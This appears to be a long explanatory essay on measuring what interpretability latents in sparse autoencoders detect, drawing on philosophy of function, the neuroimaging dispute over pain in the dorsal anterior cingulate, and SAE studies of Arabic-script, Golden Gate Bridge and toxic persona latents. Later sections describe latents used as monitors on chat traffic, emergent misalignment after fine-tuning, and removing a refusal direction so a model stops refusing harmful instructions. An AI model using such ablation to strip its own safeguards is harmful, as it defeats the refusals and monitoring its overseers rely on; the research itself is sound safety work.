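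The most damaging objection is that selection can't separate properties that always occurred together. Jerry Fodor made this point about frogs in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves past, including flies. Where frogs evolved, nearly all such things were food, so the frog's evolutionary history fits "fly detector" and "small dark moving thing detector" equally well. Defenders of the account disagree on the answer. Millikan's version favours food, because the rest of the frog needed the signal to track food. Neander's favours small dark moving things, because the frog's visual system responds to them.

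If medical advice and the phrase "consult your doctor" always appeared together in the training data, the labels "medical advice" and "consult your doctor" would have identical hit rates and precision on that data. More data of the same kind would not help the researcher choose between the labels, because that requires texts with the advice but not the phrase, or the phrase but not the advice.

Robert Cummins gave the other account in *Functional Analysis* (1975). On this causal-role view, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, and its history is irrelevant. The heart functions as a pump relative to the body's capacity to transport oxygen and food. For a network, the researcher first names a capacity, such as answering programmers' questions, and then asks what the component contributes to it. This favours taking base rates from present traffic,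 where the network exercises that capacity. Firing rates alone are not enough, because a latent can fire reliably on bug reports and contribute nothing to the answer. The researcher also has to alter the component's activation and see how the output changes.

The causal-role account assigns too many functions, because a part has one for every capacity it contributes to that a researcher wants to explain. A heart contributes to the body's capacity to make sounds a doctor can hear, so relative to that capacity its function is thumping. Cummins answered that an analysis is worth giving only when the parts do something simpler than the whole and different in kind, which rules out silly cases but leaves many serious ones. Malfunction is also hard to explain on this account. If a latent starts firing on recipes after a cooking site adopts the model, and those firings affect the replies, then the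 latent has a new function even though its weights are frozen, and calling the firings errors requires an outside standard.

Philosophers have not settled on either account, but interpretability researchers do not need to wait for them to do so. The first row of the table is a selected-effect claim, and the second is close to a causal-role claim. Either or both can be true of the same latent. Problems arise when a researcher measures on data suited to one kind of claim but states the conclusion as the other.

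### Two ways to set a prior in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have faced this choice in "decoding" software, which repeats Poldrack's calculation for many topic labels to find which ones the activity at a brain location suggests. Each label needs a prior, and two widely used methods get theirs from different sources.

The method that goes with the BrainMap database takes the prior from the database. NBCLab's *Appendix I*, a neuroimaging laboratory's step-by-step description, defines this prior as the number of studies with the label divided by the total number of labels applied across all studies. By this convention, a label that appears on 20% of studies gets a prior of 10% if every study carries two labels.

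Neurosynth, a database of words and brain coordinates extracted automatically from published articles, applies Bayes' rule with a prior that the user sets, 0.5 by default. NBCLab's *Appendix II* calls 0.5 "admittedly, a poor prediction" and says the resulting probabilities are unlikely to be accurate, though they can still be used to measure effect size. The choice of prior can change the conclusion. Poldrack's counts for Broca's area made language the more likely explanation under one prior but not another.

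### The dispute over pain

In 2015 researchers began to argue publicly about this choice of prior. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region on the inner surface of the brain's frontal lobes, becomes active in studies of many different things. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used the 10,903 studies then in Neurosynth to look for the best single account of it. They compared four terms, "pain" (410 studies), "executive" (531), "conflict" (246) and "salience" (222), at eight points along the region. Activity was significant evidence for pain at seven of the points, for conflict at one, and for the other two terms at none.

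They anticipated the concern about base rates and gave two answers. First, some of the terms they tested were more common than "pain" and some were less common, and frequency showed no relation to the results. Second, Neurosynth's prior of 0.5 for every term kept common terms from dominating rare ones. They also warned readers that a figure of 0.82 did not mean an 82% chance that an activation came from a study of pain.

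Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, thought this conceded far too much to support the title. *Still not selective* (Yarkoni, 2015) shows that "pain" appears in only about 3.5% of the database's studies. With that as the prior, the probability of "pain" given activity does not exceed about 20% anywhere in the brain, and it is 10% or less at most points in the dACC. The same data give 70% to 90% with a prior of 0.5.

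These numbers are consistent with each other. Raising the probability from 3.5% to 20% requires a likelihood ratio of about 7, and with even prior odds a ratio of 7 gives 87%. Raising it from 3.5% to 10% requires a ratio of about 3, the top of the range considered weak under Poldrack's convention. So activity at most points in the region is modest evidence for pain, which can look overwhelming or negligible depending on the prior.

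The prior also decides which term comes first. Three ways of ranking terms gave three different winners.

| Ranking by | What lifts a term | Outcome in the dACC |
|---|---|---|
| z-score, which measures how sure one can be that some association exists | A strong association, or many studies | "Pain" first at six of the eight points (Lieberman and Eisenberger) |
| Probability with a prior of 0.5 | A high likelihood ratio, which is noisy for rare terms | At one point, "experiencing" 86%, "pain" 82%, "empathic" 81% (Yarkoni) |
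| Probability with the database's own frequencies | A high ratio, or being a popular research topic | "Motor" well ahead of "pain" (Yarkoni) |

"Motor" appears in about 18% of studies. Even if activity in the dACC had no connection with movement, the probability of "motor" given that activity would still be 18%, which is already higher than the 10% for pain. Yarkoni is therefore right that "motor" is a better guess than "pain" about a study drawn at random from this literature, but his ranking does not show that the region responds especially to movement. Lieberman and Eisenberger were nearer to asking which terms the activity makes more likely, and a uniform prior is defensible for that question. Its only fault is that it does not describe any real set of studies. If each of Neurosynth's 3,000 or so terms had a probability of 0.5, the average abstract would contain 1,500 of them.

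The 3.5% figure is how often neuroscientists write "pain" in an abstract, and Yarkoni did not claim that it was the true prior either. Pain might be ten times as common in life as in their studies. He had chosen a prior of 0.5 for the Neurosynth website so that users could compare terms, knowing that it hid the differences in base rates. He concluded that reverse inference requires priors.

In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues examined one of the seven points that had favoured pain. Wager's laboratory read the titles and abstracts of 240 of the 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of it, and found that 12% were about pain and half were about cognition. This is equivalent to reading a latent's firings on one corpus and counting how many fit the label. The 12% is a sound estimate of precision for that database, and it shows that nobody should read dACC activity in a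 new study as a sign of pain. It is weaker evidence against any special link with pain, because 12% against a base rate of 3.5% still implies a likelihood ratio of nearly 4, and the large share for cognition partly reflects how much neuroscientists study cognition.

### Who chose the rivals

The dispute was also about what the database contained and which parts of it the analysis used. Lieberman and Eisenberger had mostly tested pain against executive control, conflict and salience. In his first reply, *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, Yarkoni (2015) compared this to asking people to choose a favourite colour from four and concluding that green is the only colour people like. Neurosynth could rank more than 3,000 terms, and the main analysis left out several that were also associated with the dorsal anterior cingulate, including fear, reward and autonomic control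 (the regulation of functions such as heartbeat and sweating).

Lieberman and Eisenberger answered that they had meant "selective" in the weak sense that pain was a more reliable source of dACC activity than "the other terms of interest". They saw fear and autonomic responses as distress reactions related to pain, not alternatives to it. They also noted that brain-imaging researchers routinely call a region selective after testing a few categories.

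Yarkoni objected that the weak sense lets researchers determine the result by choosing which functions are interesting. Using the same procedure but leaving out pain, one researcher could publish a paper showing that the dACC is selective for fear, and another could do the same for reward. He proposed a stricter standard, under which a region is selective for a function if it has a robust association with that function and a negligible one with all readily available alternatives, and if the researchers have made sure that the main candidates in the literature are well represented in the data. He admitted that researchers must still judge which alternatives count.

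Yarkoni has the much stronger argument. Lieberman and Eisenberger had evidence for the third kind of claim in the table at the start of this section, that activity distinguishes pain from three stated rivals, but their title reads much more like the fourth. A title naming the three rivals would have avoided most of the criticism. Someone who tests a "deception" latent against passages about cooking and weather has the same problem, because they haven't tested it against the obvious rivals, such as stories, jokes and honest mistakes.

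A complete list of rivals would not have fixed another problem, which Yarkoni thought was more serious in this case than researchers' habit of reporting the activations they expect. Pain is easy to produce in a scanner, but emotion is harder, and many studies rely on pictures that upset people only mildly. Even if the dACC played the same part in pain and emotion, the database would show a stronger link with pain because the pain was stronger. The same thing can happen in a probe set that pairs blatant threats with faint sarcasm. A latent that responds to any kind of hostility would fire more on the threats, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it distinguishes threats from sarcasm.

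## Measuring a component on pretraining data

Yarkoni objected that Lieberman and Eisenberger had themselves chosen which alternatives to compare with pain. Running a component on a large random sample of pretraining data avoids that choice. The sample contains recipes, legal notices, code and spam in roughly the same proportions as the training data, and some of those texts may activate the component for reasons nobody would have thought to test. BERT's neuron 221 looked like a detector of song meanings on a narrow corpus, but a broad corpus would probably have turned up the air battles and the briefcases as well, if researchers had read beyond the top ten examples.

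The other argument for this choice is the selected-effect argument, that pretraining formed the component. For a sparse autoencoder, how often a concept appears in the training data also helps determine which latents exist. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents dedicated to particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements that appeared often in the training data almost always had a dedicated latent, while those that appeared rarely or not at all had none. They could not tell whether this pattern came from the model's training data or the SAE's, because the two mixtures were very similar.

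### From a corpus to two estimates

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well the label "lighthouses" fits a latent. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The researcher first picks a corpus as close as possible to the model's training data and draws documents from it at random. Tokens from the same document are not independent evidence. If the latent fires 50 times in one long article about a lighthouse, that is much weaker evidence about its label than one firing in each of 50 articles. Taking a single short passage from each document avoids most of this problem. If every document is equally likely to be chosen, a forum post counts as much as a book, so a researcher who wants a rate per token should draw documents with probability proportional to their length. When Bricken and colleagues collected activations to train their SAE, they compromised by taking 250 tokens from each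 of 40 million passages and shuffling them together.

An activation threshold of zero counts many faint firings, so the researcher should record the strength of each firing, not just whether the latent fired. In this example, the latent fires in 10,000 of a million passages. The researcher sorts those passages into four bands by peak activation, draws 100 from each band, and has a human or model judge decide whether each one concerns lighthouses. The judge should not see the activations.

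| Peak activation | Passages in the band | Correct, of 100 judged | Estimated correct in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 8,000 | 12 | 960 |
| 2 to 4 | 1,500 | 55 | 825 |
| 4 to 6 | 400 | 90 | 360 |
| 6 to 8 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

The judge approved 256 of the 400 passages, or 64%. That is not the latent's precision, because the judge read all of the strongest firings and only one in 80 of the weakest. Each band has to count in proportion to its size:

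precision = sum over bands of (band's share of firings × share correct in the band).

This gives 2,244 out of 10,000, or 22%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the sum over bands of w²p(1 − p)/n, where w is a band's share of the firings, p the share correct and n the number judged. Here it is about 5 points, so precision lies between roughly 17% and 28%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the weakest band. If the researcher made 280 of the 400 judgements there, 80 in the next band and 20 in each of the others, the margin would fall to about 3.5 points.

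Estimating the hit rate requires knowing how many lighthouse passages the latent missed, and those are among the 990,000 on which it did not activate. Suppose the judge reads 1,000 of these and finds no lighthouses. If 0.3% of the 990,000 mentioned a lighthouse, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. So the latent could have missed as many as 2,970 passages, compared with the 2,244 it caught, and the hit rate could be anywhere from 43% to 100%.

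To show a hit rate of at least 90%, the judge would have to read about 12,000 silent passages without finding a single lighthouse. A language model can do that cheaply, but a judge that wrongly finds a lighthouse in one passage in 1,000 would report about a dozen false misses. The estimated hit rate would then be about 69% even for a latent that missed nothing. For a rare concept, the judge's false alarms therefore matter more than the sample size, and a person should recheck every miss the model reports.

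### Arabic script: a concept that a program can recognise

Bricken and colleagues avoided the need for a judge by studying concepts that a short program can identify. One latent in their one-layer transformer, out of 4,096 in the SAE they studied most closely, seemed to respond to Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use. The script occupies its own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so a program can check whether a string *s* belongs to it. They gave each token a score, the logarithm of

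P(s | Arabic script) / P(s).

The numerator is the probability of the string s within Arabic-script text, and the denominator is its probability in the whole dataset. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script), so the probability of the string cancels out. The score uses 1 for P(Arabic script | s) if every character is in the Arabic ranges and one in ten billion otherwise. About 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic script. If P(Arabic script) is 0.0013, a purely Arabic string gets a ratio of about 770, and a string with one character outside those ranges gets less than one in ten million. The score is therefore close to a yes-or-no test of whether the string is entirely in Arabic script.

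A component can respond to earlier text as well as to the current token, so the researchers scored several strings ending at each token and kept the highest score. For tokens that hold only part of a character, they sampled occurrences and used the share that came from Arabic script.

This ratio is a proxy for the concept, measuring how Arabic a string is. The latent's own likelihood ratio is a different quantity, which can be calculated from the reported figures. Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Dividing the odds of Arabic script after a firing by the odds before it gives a likelihood ratio of about 3,300.

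Precision rose with activation strength, from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5. Even the weakest firings multiplied the odds of Arabic script by more than 250, so they were very strong evidence despite their 25% precision. The 81% precision applies only to data with as much Arabic as the Pile, the model's training data. On a corpus where one token in 100,000 was Arabic script, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 3%.

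They called the latent "quite specific and relatively sensitive" and reported a correlation of 0.74 between its activation and the yes-or-no version of the score over 40 million tokens, but gave no hit rate. If the latent were either on or off, that correlation and a precision of 81% would imply a hit rate of about 68%, because for rare events the correlation is roughly the square root of the product of precision and hit rate. Its activations vary in strength, so the true hit rate could be higher or lower.

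The latent's misses followed a pattern. In a random set of examples, it did not fire on five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another Arabic-script latent fired on all five. Where the tokeniser had split a character into several tokens, the latent usually fired only on the last, and a third latent fired on the first. Most of these token-level misses would disappear if hits were counted by passage, because the latent would fire somewhere else in the same text. A reported hit rate should therefore state whether it counts tokens or passages.

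A program can also be worse at recognising the concept than the component is. For a latent that responded to DNA sequences, the score used to identify DNA modelled it as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The latent correctly fired on sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases, but the score missed them. Those firings would count as false alarms in any precision calculated from that score.

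### The Golden Gate Bridge: rating precision by strength

No program can reliably decide whether a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge, since a writer can refer to the bridge without naming it. For this reason Templeton and colleagues relied on Claude 3 Opus as the judge, and it gave each firing a score:

- 0 if the label was irrelevant to the whole passage
- 1 if it was only vaguely related, or related to text far from the token that fired
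- 2 if it was loosely related to that token, or related to the text near it
- 3 if it cleanly identified the text that fired

They then plotted the share of each score at every activation level and checked some of the ratings by hand. For the bridge latent, scores were high when it fired strongly and fell as its firing weakened.

Templeton and colleagues offered several explanations for the latent's weak firings. The model might use activation strength to express confidence that the bridge is present, or the latent might respond most to central examples and less to related ones, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE might have separated the concepts imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. If weak firings are noise, the researcher can raise the threshold and keep the label, but if they come from related landmarks, the label is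 too narrow.

A critic replied in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* that most of the latent's firings have nothing to do with the bridge. By Anthropic's own ratings, the critic wrote, the text at the median firing was "irrelevant" to the bridge, and the label fitted fewer than 10% of firings, a figure the critic estimated by eye from the published graph. The critic also objected that Templeton and colleagues sampled example texts from evenly spaced bands between zero and the maximum activation without showing how many firings each band held. Equal bands give the rare, strong firings as much space as the common, weak ones, as the unweighted 64% did in the lighthouse example. The critic suggested using deciles, which each hold a tenth of the firings, or printing each band's share of firings.

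One reader answered in the comments that activation strength matters, because removing weak activations changes the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. The reader proposed dividing the activation that fits the label by the total activation. Templeton and colleagues had similarly written that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They had also found that rounding weak activations down to zero could improve precision without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. In the lighthouse example, weighting each firing by the midpoint of its band raises precision from 22% to 39%. The reader conceded that weak firings still take part in other computations, so a label that ignores them leaves part of the latent unexplained.

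Both sides are right about different claims. The label "the Golden Gate Bridge latent" implies that the bridge is present whenever the latent fires. If any activation above zero counts as firing, the critic's reading of the graph suggests that the bridge is usually absent. Weak firings can still be strong evidence for a concept, as they were for Arabic script. Stating a threshold with the label would have settled most of the argument. For example, one could describe the latent as detecting the bridge above half its maximum activation, if the scores become reliable there.

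The hit rate, or how often the latent activates on text about its concept, remained largely unmeasured. Templeton and colleagues explained that it is hard to generate such text in an unbiased way. They checked the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every one. This is good evidence that the latent does not depend on English words, but weak evidence about passing mentions, because an encyclopedia's first sentence is a very central example of text about its subject. The critic proposed searching a corpus for "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the latent's activation on each occurrence. That test is easy to run and would cover passing mentions, but it would miss texts that call it "the bridge" or misspell the name.

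### What practice has become

Researchers now rely more on automated scores and less on studies of single latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEBench as the standard benchmark for SAEs. One of its tests checks whether a model-written description of a latent predicts the latent's activation on texts that weren't used to write the description. Papers still differ in which activating texts they give the model that writes the descriptions.

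Testing a description on held-out texts is an improvement, because the description can't succeed just by fitting the examples that produced it, but the resulting score is still not a precision on pretraining data. In part of their analysis, Ghosh and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating texts and the share of silent texts that the description classifies correctly. The second share is easy to get right for a rare concept, since a random silent text almost never contains it. If a description is perfect on the silent texts, a score of 0.70 means that it fits only 40% of the activating ones. Interpreting the score therefore requires the two shares separately and the activation strengths from which the activating texts were drawn.

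### When the real pretraining data is unavailable

Researchers can measure a component on pretraining data only if they have that data. Some models are released with their data, as the Pythia models were with the Pile, but the developers of many others, including Meta's Llama models, have not disclosed theirs. Researchers who work for a developer may have access to the data but be unable to share it. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text similar to parts of Claude's pretraining data, but they collected the example texts for their latents from the Pile and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Neither source contained conversations in the format Claude's users see.

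Public web text usually stands in for a model's pretraining data. Ghosh and colleagues trained all their SAEs for models from three different families on FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages. FineWeb's mixture of languages, code and books will not exactly match the pretraining data of any of the three, so a firing rate measured on it will be wrong for components that respond to something it over- or under-represents. The Arabic-script latent would appear to fire far less often, and less precisely, on a corpus filtered for English.

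Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, used text generated by the model itself. A language model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text, so text it generates without a prompt should resemble that distribution. They gave each model only the start-of-text token and let it continue, collecting about 100 million tokens for most models. They trained SAEs on this text and compared them with SAEs trained on the Pile and on FineWeb.

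Training SAEs on generated text gave mixed results. The researchers called a latent "fake" if it fired on more than 10% of random token sequences, since a latent for a meaningful concept should not. SAEs trained on generated text had fewer fake latents in five of seven models. They also did better in 12 of 18 tests that used the SAE to classify texts, for example by topic or sentiment. But the researchers also trained each SAE twice from different random starting points and measured the share of latents that reappeared. That share was lower with generated text than with the Pile in all five models they compared, and lower than with FineWeb in four of the five. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 9.1% with generated text and 10.7% with the Pile.

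The two models that did not have fewer fake latents were both Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. This fits the researchers' explanation that the public corpora overlap closely with Pythia's training data, and it suggests using the real training data whenever it is available. Generated text also lacks variety. Only 0.4% of the vocabulary ever appeared as the first token in text from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, compared with 21% for GPT-2. The researchers suspected that this explained the lower stability.

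Their tests concerned how well the SAEs worked, not whether generated text gives the right firing rates. It may not, because a model's unprompted samples will rarely include the rarest material in its training data, and 100 million tokens are a tiny fraction of that data. Before trusting generated text for a model whose data is secret, a researcher could count a Pythia latent's firings on the Pile and on text Pythia generates, and compare the rates.

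### Random or diverse samples

Even with the right corpus, the researcher has to decide which parts of it to use. Ghosh and colleagues compared two ways to choose activations for training an SAE, random sampling and farthest-point sampling. The latter builds a varied set by repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those already chosen. They tested both methods on three language models and four SAE designs, using between 5 million and 50 million tokens, with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens as a reference.

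Random sampling gave better reconstruction of the model's activations and better results on several tests that altered latents to change the model's output. Diverse sampling gave latents that were easier to label, with a higher automated score in 79% of matched comparisons. It did this by making the data less like the full stream. For Gemma-2-2B, activations in the diverse 5-million-token sample were 29% larger on average than in the full stream, while random samples matched the stream almost exactly.

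A diverse sample is unsuitable for measuring base rates because it over-represents unusual activations by design, which would inflate the firing rate of any latent that responds to them. An SAE's high average label score may also partly reflect an unusual training sample, so a reader comparing two SAEs should know how each team chose its data.

The amount of training data also changes which latents an SAE learns. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a latent in the 500-million-token reference, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. When Ghosh and colleagues paired the closest latents despite weak alignment, they matched a latent for medical topics, particularly cancer, with one for mathematical expressions and code. Precision and hit rate measured for a latent therefore apply only to that SAE, and a researcher who retrains it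 has to measure them again.

### When a component never fires

Most measurements of rare components include too few firings to estimate a firing rate reliably. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this definition, about 2% of latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. "Dead" is a reasonable working term, but a latent that never fired in the sample may still fire at a low rate.

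If tokens are independent and the latent fires on a fraction p of them, the chance of seeing no firings in n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3. So if the latent never fires in a sample of n tokens, its firing rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For a sample of 10 million tokens, that bound is 3 in 10 million, a rate that would still produce 300,000 firings in a trillion tokens.

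Real tokens are not independent, so the bound is looser than 3 in 10 million. If the sample consists of 250 tokens from each of 40,000 documents, it is safer to count documents. None of the 40,000 contained a firing, so up to 3 in 40,000 similar documents might. A trillion tokens sampled the same way would come from 4 billion documents, of which up to 300,000 could contain a firing. If a latent that fires in a passage tends to fire on 20 of its tokens, that makes up to 6 million firings. Taking one token from each of 10 million documents would bring the bound back close to 3 in 10 million, but the model would have to process far more text.

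A latent could plausibly be meaningful but rare. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE becomes more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency reaches slightly less than one divided by the number of live latents. Their largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so the threshold was slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. A latent that fired once for each mention of a concept at that threshold would have a more than 40% chance of not firing in 10 million tokens, and would then look dead.

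Many latents that almost never fire are probably junk. When Bricken and colleagues plotted how often latents fired, some of their SAEs showed two clusters, one around one token in 100,000 and another around one in 10 million. Readers could interpret almost all the latents in the first cluster and almost none in the second, and the researchers thought the second cluster was an artefact of SAE training. A latent that never fires in 10 million tokens could be such an artefact or a detector for something the corpus hardly ever mentions. With 3 billion independent tokens, zero firings would lower the upper bound on the firing rate to one in a billion. A latent that fired on one token in 10 million would produce about 300 firings to read.

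## Measuring a component on deployment traffic

A company that uses a latent as an alarm needs to know the latent's precision on its users' conversations, because that is where the alarm will run. It can measure this directly by collecting last week's firings, judging a sample and reporting the share that fit the label. Deployment traffic already contains the concept and its lookalikes in their natural proportions, so the company doesn't have to guess the prevalence or apply Bayes' rule. An estimate carried over from pretraining data requires that guess, and it also assumes that false alarms are as common in users' requests as on web pages. That assumption would be false for the invented latent that fired about fifty times as often on concept-free code as on prose.

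The hit rate, however, is no easier to measure on traffic than on web text.

### What traffic contains that web text lacks

Before a chat model processes a conversation, software wraps each message in a template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens that show where the message begins and who wrote it. Web pages almost never contain these markers, so a latent can look quite different on web text than in chats. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes one such latent in an SAE for GPT-4o. The web documents that activated it most strongly were explanatory and instructional, and GPT-5 labelled it accordingly. In chats, it was most active on the last token of the marker that opens each assistant reply, and it was the most active latent on that token.

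Nearly every chat contains a reply, so this latent would fire in nearly every conversation, and its firing would be no evidence that a conversation contained explanations. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent, partly because strengthening it made the model's answers clear and practical, while weakening it made them whimsical. The web label was reasonable because explanatory writing resembles ChatGPT's usual tone, but a researcher with only web text could not have found the marker.

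The markers also have to match across datasets. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on an SAE's latents to recognise harmful prompts about bioweapons. They found that if the model's training text tagged the human and the assistant, the data for the SAE and the classifier needed the tags too. They also compared summarising a prompt by a latent's activation on the last token with summarising it by the latent's highest activation on any token. The highest activation worked better on synthetic prompts but worse on the set they called "human". They were not sure why, but the difference is a clear reason to choose the rule for counting a firing on real traffic.

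Much of the text in a chat comes from the model. A latent for insults might fire on a user's insult, on the model's refusal to repeat it, or on an insult that the model wrote. A company would respond differently to each, so the researcher should record who wrote the token on which the latent fired.

Sessions in which a model uses tools can be very long and include files, search results and error messages that neither the user nor the model wrote. Length alone raises the chance that a session contains a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent fires falsely on one token in 100,000. If tokens were independent, a chat of 1,000 tokens would have a 1% chance of at least one false alarm, and a session of 200,000 tokens would have an 86% chance. Real firings come in clusters, which lowers the second figure, but one false-alarm rate pooled across chats and long sessions would describe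 neither.

### From a sample of conversations to a precision

In this invented example, a company wants to use a latent labelled "phishing" to choose conversations for review. It draws 200,000 conversations at random from the first two weeks of March, and the latent fires in 1,000 of them. A judge reads 300 of those in full, without seeing the activations, and finds that in 45 of them someone was trying to write a phishing message. Precision is 15%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points.

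Messages from one conversation, like tokens from one document, are not independent, so the company should sample whole conversations. Conversations from the same user may not be independent either. If one customer's script opened 200 of the 1,000 conversations, about 60 of the 300 that the judge read would contain the same request, and the true margin would be wider than 4 points. The company can correct for this by calculating the margin with the user as the unit.

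The 15% precision applies only to the period, products, model version and threshold used to measure it, so the record should include all four. If phishing attempts become twice as common by September and nothing else changes, the odds that a firing is correct double from 15:85 to 30:85, and precision rises to 26%. If a bank adopts the model for customer service and its customers paste in suspicious emails to ask whether they are genuine, the latent fires on those emails too, and precision drops even though the number of people writing phishing messages hasn't changed.

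The firing rate is easy to track every day because it needs no judge, and a sudden change in it is a good reason to judge a new sample. A steady rate is weaker reassurance, because the number of correct firings per thousand could fall from 150 to 50 without changing the rate. The company therefore also needs to judge a fresh sample at regular intervals, even if it is only 100 firings a month.

A change in the firing rate can also come from the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes fine-tuning models (training them further on a smaller dataset) on mixtures of good and bad answers. With only 5% bad answers, the toxic persona latent became noticeably more active, although the models still scored 0% on tests of misbehaviour. A company that saw such a rise in live traffic might wrongly attribute it to its users. To tell the two causes apart, it can keep a fixed set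 of old conversations and rerun them through every new version of the model. Any change in the rate on that set comes from the model, so a change that appears only in live traffic comes from the users.

### Web text, chat text and the SAE

Many SAEs are trained on web text using the activations of base models, which have had pretraining but no chat training. Whether a researcher can use one on a deployed chat model depends on how much chat training changed the model and how much chats differ from web pages.

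In 2024, interpretability researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model also work on its chat version. They trained SAEs on the Pile for pairs of base and chat models, replaced the chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. In Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE did almost as well as one trained on the chat model itself, and Qwen1.5 0.5B gave similar results. The base model's SAE did not transfer well in the first version of Google's Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training. The comparisons excluded extremely large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and which the transferred SAEs reconstructed badly.

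Nearly all of those tests used web text. The same researchers then trained two SAEs on the same model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one with text from the Pile and the other with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real chats. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers put the model's chat markers around the text from both datasets. Each SAE explained about 81% of the variance in activations on its own kind of text and about 75% on the other kind.

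That gap seems small, but it was much larger for one behaviour that matters in deployment. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, measured just before the model replies. Removing it from a model's activations stops most refusals. The researchers compared how well each SAE captured it in four ways:

- They passed the activations through the SAE, recomputed the direction and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The chat-trained SAE was closer.
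- They measured the squared error of the recomputed direction, which also accounts for its length. The chat-trained SAE had the smaller error.
- They rebuilt the direction from a few latents at a time. The web-trained SAE needed more than 32 latents to beat a single latent from the chat-trained one.
- They removed the most similar latent's direction from the model and gave it 100 harmful instructions. The chat-trained SAE's latent was better at preventing refusals, and even slightly better than the refusal direction itself.

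The two most important latents in the chat-trained SAE fired on the markers that follow a harmful request. In the web-trained SAE, the most important latent often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and the next fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers suspected that harmful instructions were too rare in the Pile to get one of the SAE's 32,768 latents, which is consistent with Templeton and colleagues' findings on chemical elements. The researchers also trained SAEs on the base model, and the one trained on chat text captured the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model with web text. The choice of text therefore mattered more than the choice of model, at least in one very small model with one SAE per dataset.

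Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, found the same order of importance in six larger models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained SAEs on base models with web text. Switching to chat text raised the SAEs' share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and also switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. Both changes made little difference for the Qwen2.5 models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

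### Chat training changes when latents fire

An SAE can reconstruct both a base model's and a chat model's activations while using very different latents for each. The successful transfer of SAEs from base to chat models was usually explained by the two models having similar activations. Galichin and colleagues checked this by running both versions of each model on the same web text. On 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The SAEs still reconstructed the chat model's activations reasonably well on these tokens, but the number of latents active in both versions divided by the number active in either was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE allows 100 active latents per token, so between about 18 and 67 of them were the same.

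Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They argue that chat training mostly changes when existing latents fire and creates few new ones. If so, a label from the base model might still describe the latent's direction correctly, while the firing rate, hit rate and precision measured on that model are out of date. It is unclear how much these figures change, because they calculated the overlap only on the tokens where the two models differed most. On the other 83% to 87% of tokens, the same latents may fire nearly as often as before.

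Their example was refusal in Gemma-2-2B. In both the base and the chat version, they selected the 64 latents whose activations rose most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only five latents were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 latents reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's 64 reduced it to about 70%. However, the chat version's prompts used chat markers and the base version's used a plain line break, so some of the difference between the lists may come from the template and not from chat training. Since either could change which latents are selected, someone measuring a deployed chat model has reason to run the chat version with its real template.

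### One latent read on web pages and on chats

The toxic persona latent, whose single label covered two different lists of examples above, shows how reading web examples and reading chat examples are each useful. Its SAE has 2.1 million latents and was trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* prints web examples in which wartime pilots joke about shooting at mansions and a news report describes an award for the year's most sexist remarks. In the chat examples, one user asks the model to play a career counsellor who ignores ethics and the law, and another asks it to complete a sentence and "try to be toxic".

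Both readings describe the same kind of character, but they differ in what someone is doing with it. On web pages, a writer is usually reporting the character's words, sometimes to condemn them, as in the article about the award. In the chats, a user is often asking the model to become the character. A company would want to know about those requests, but a monitor that used this latent would probably also fire on novelists drafting a villain's lines and on moderators pasting in abuse. The web reading therefore helps predict where false alarms in chats will come from, even if it is a poor guide to what a typical firing there means.

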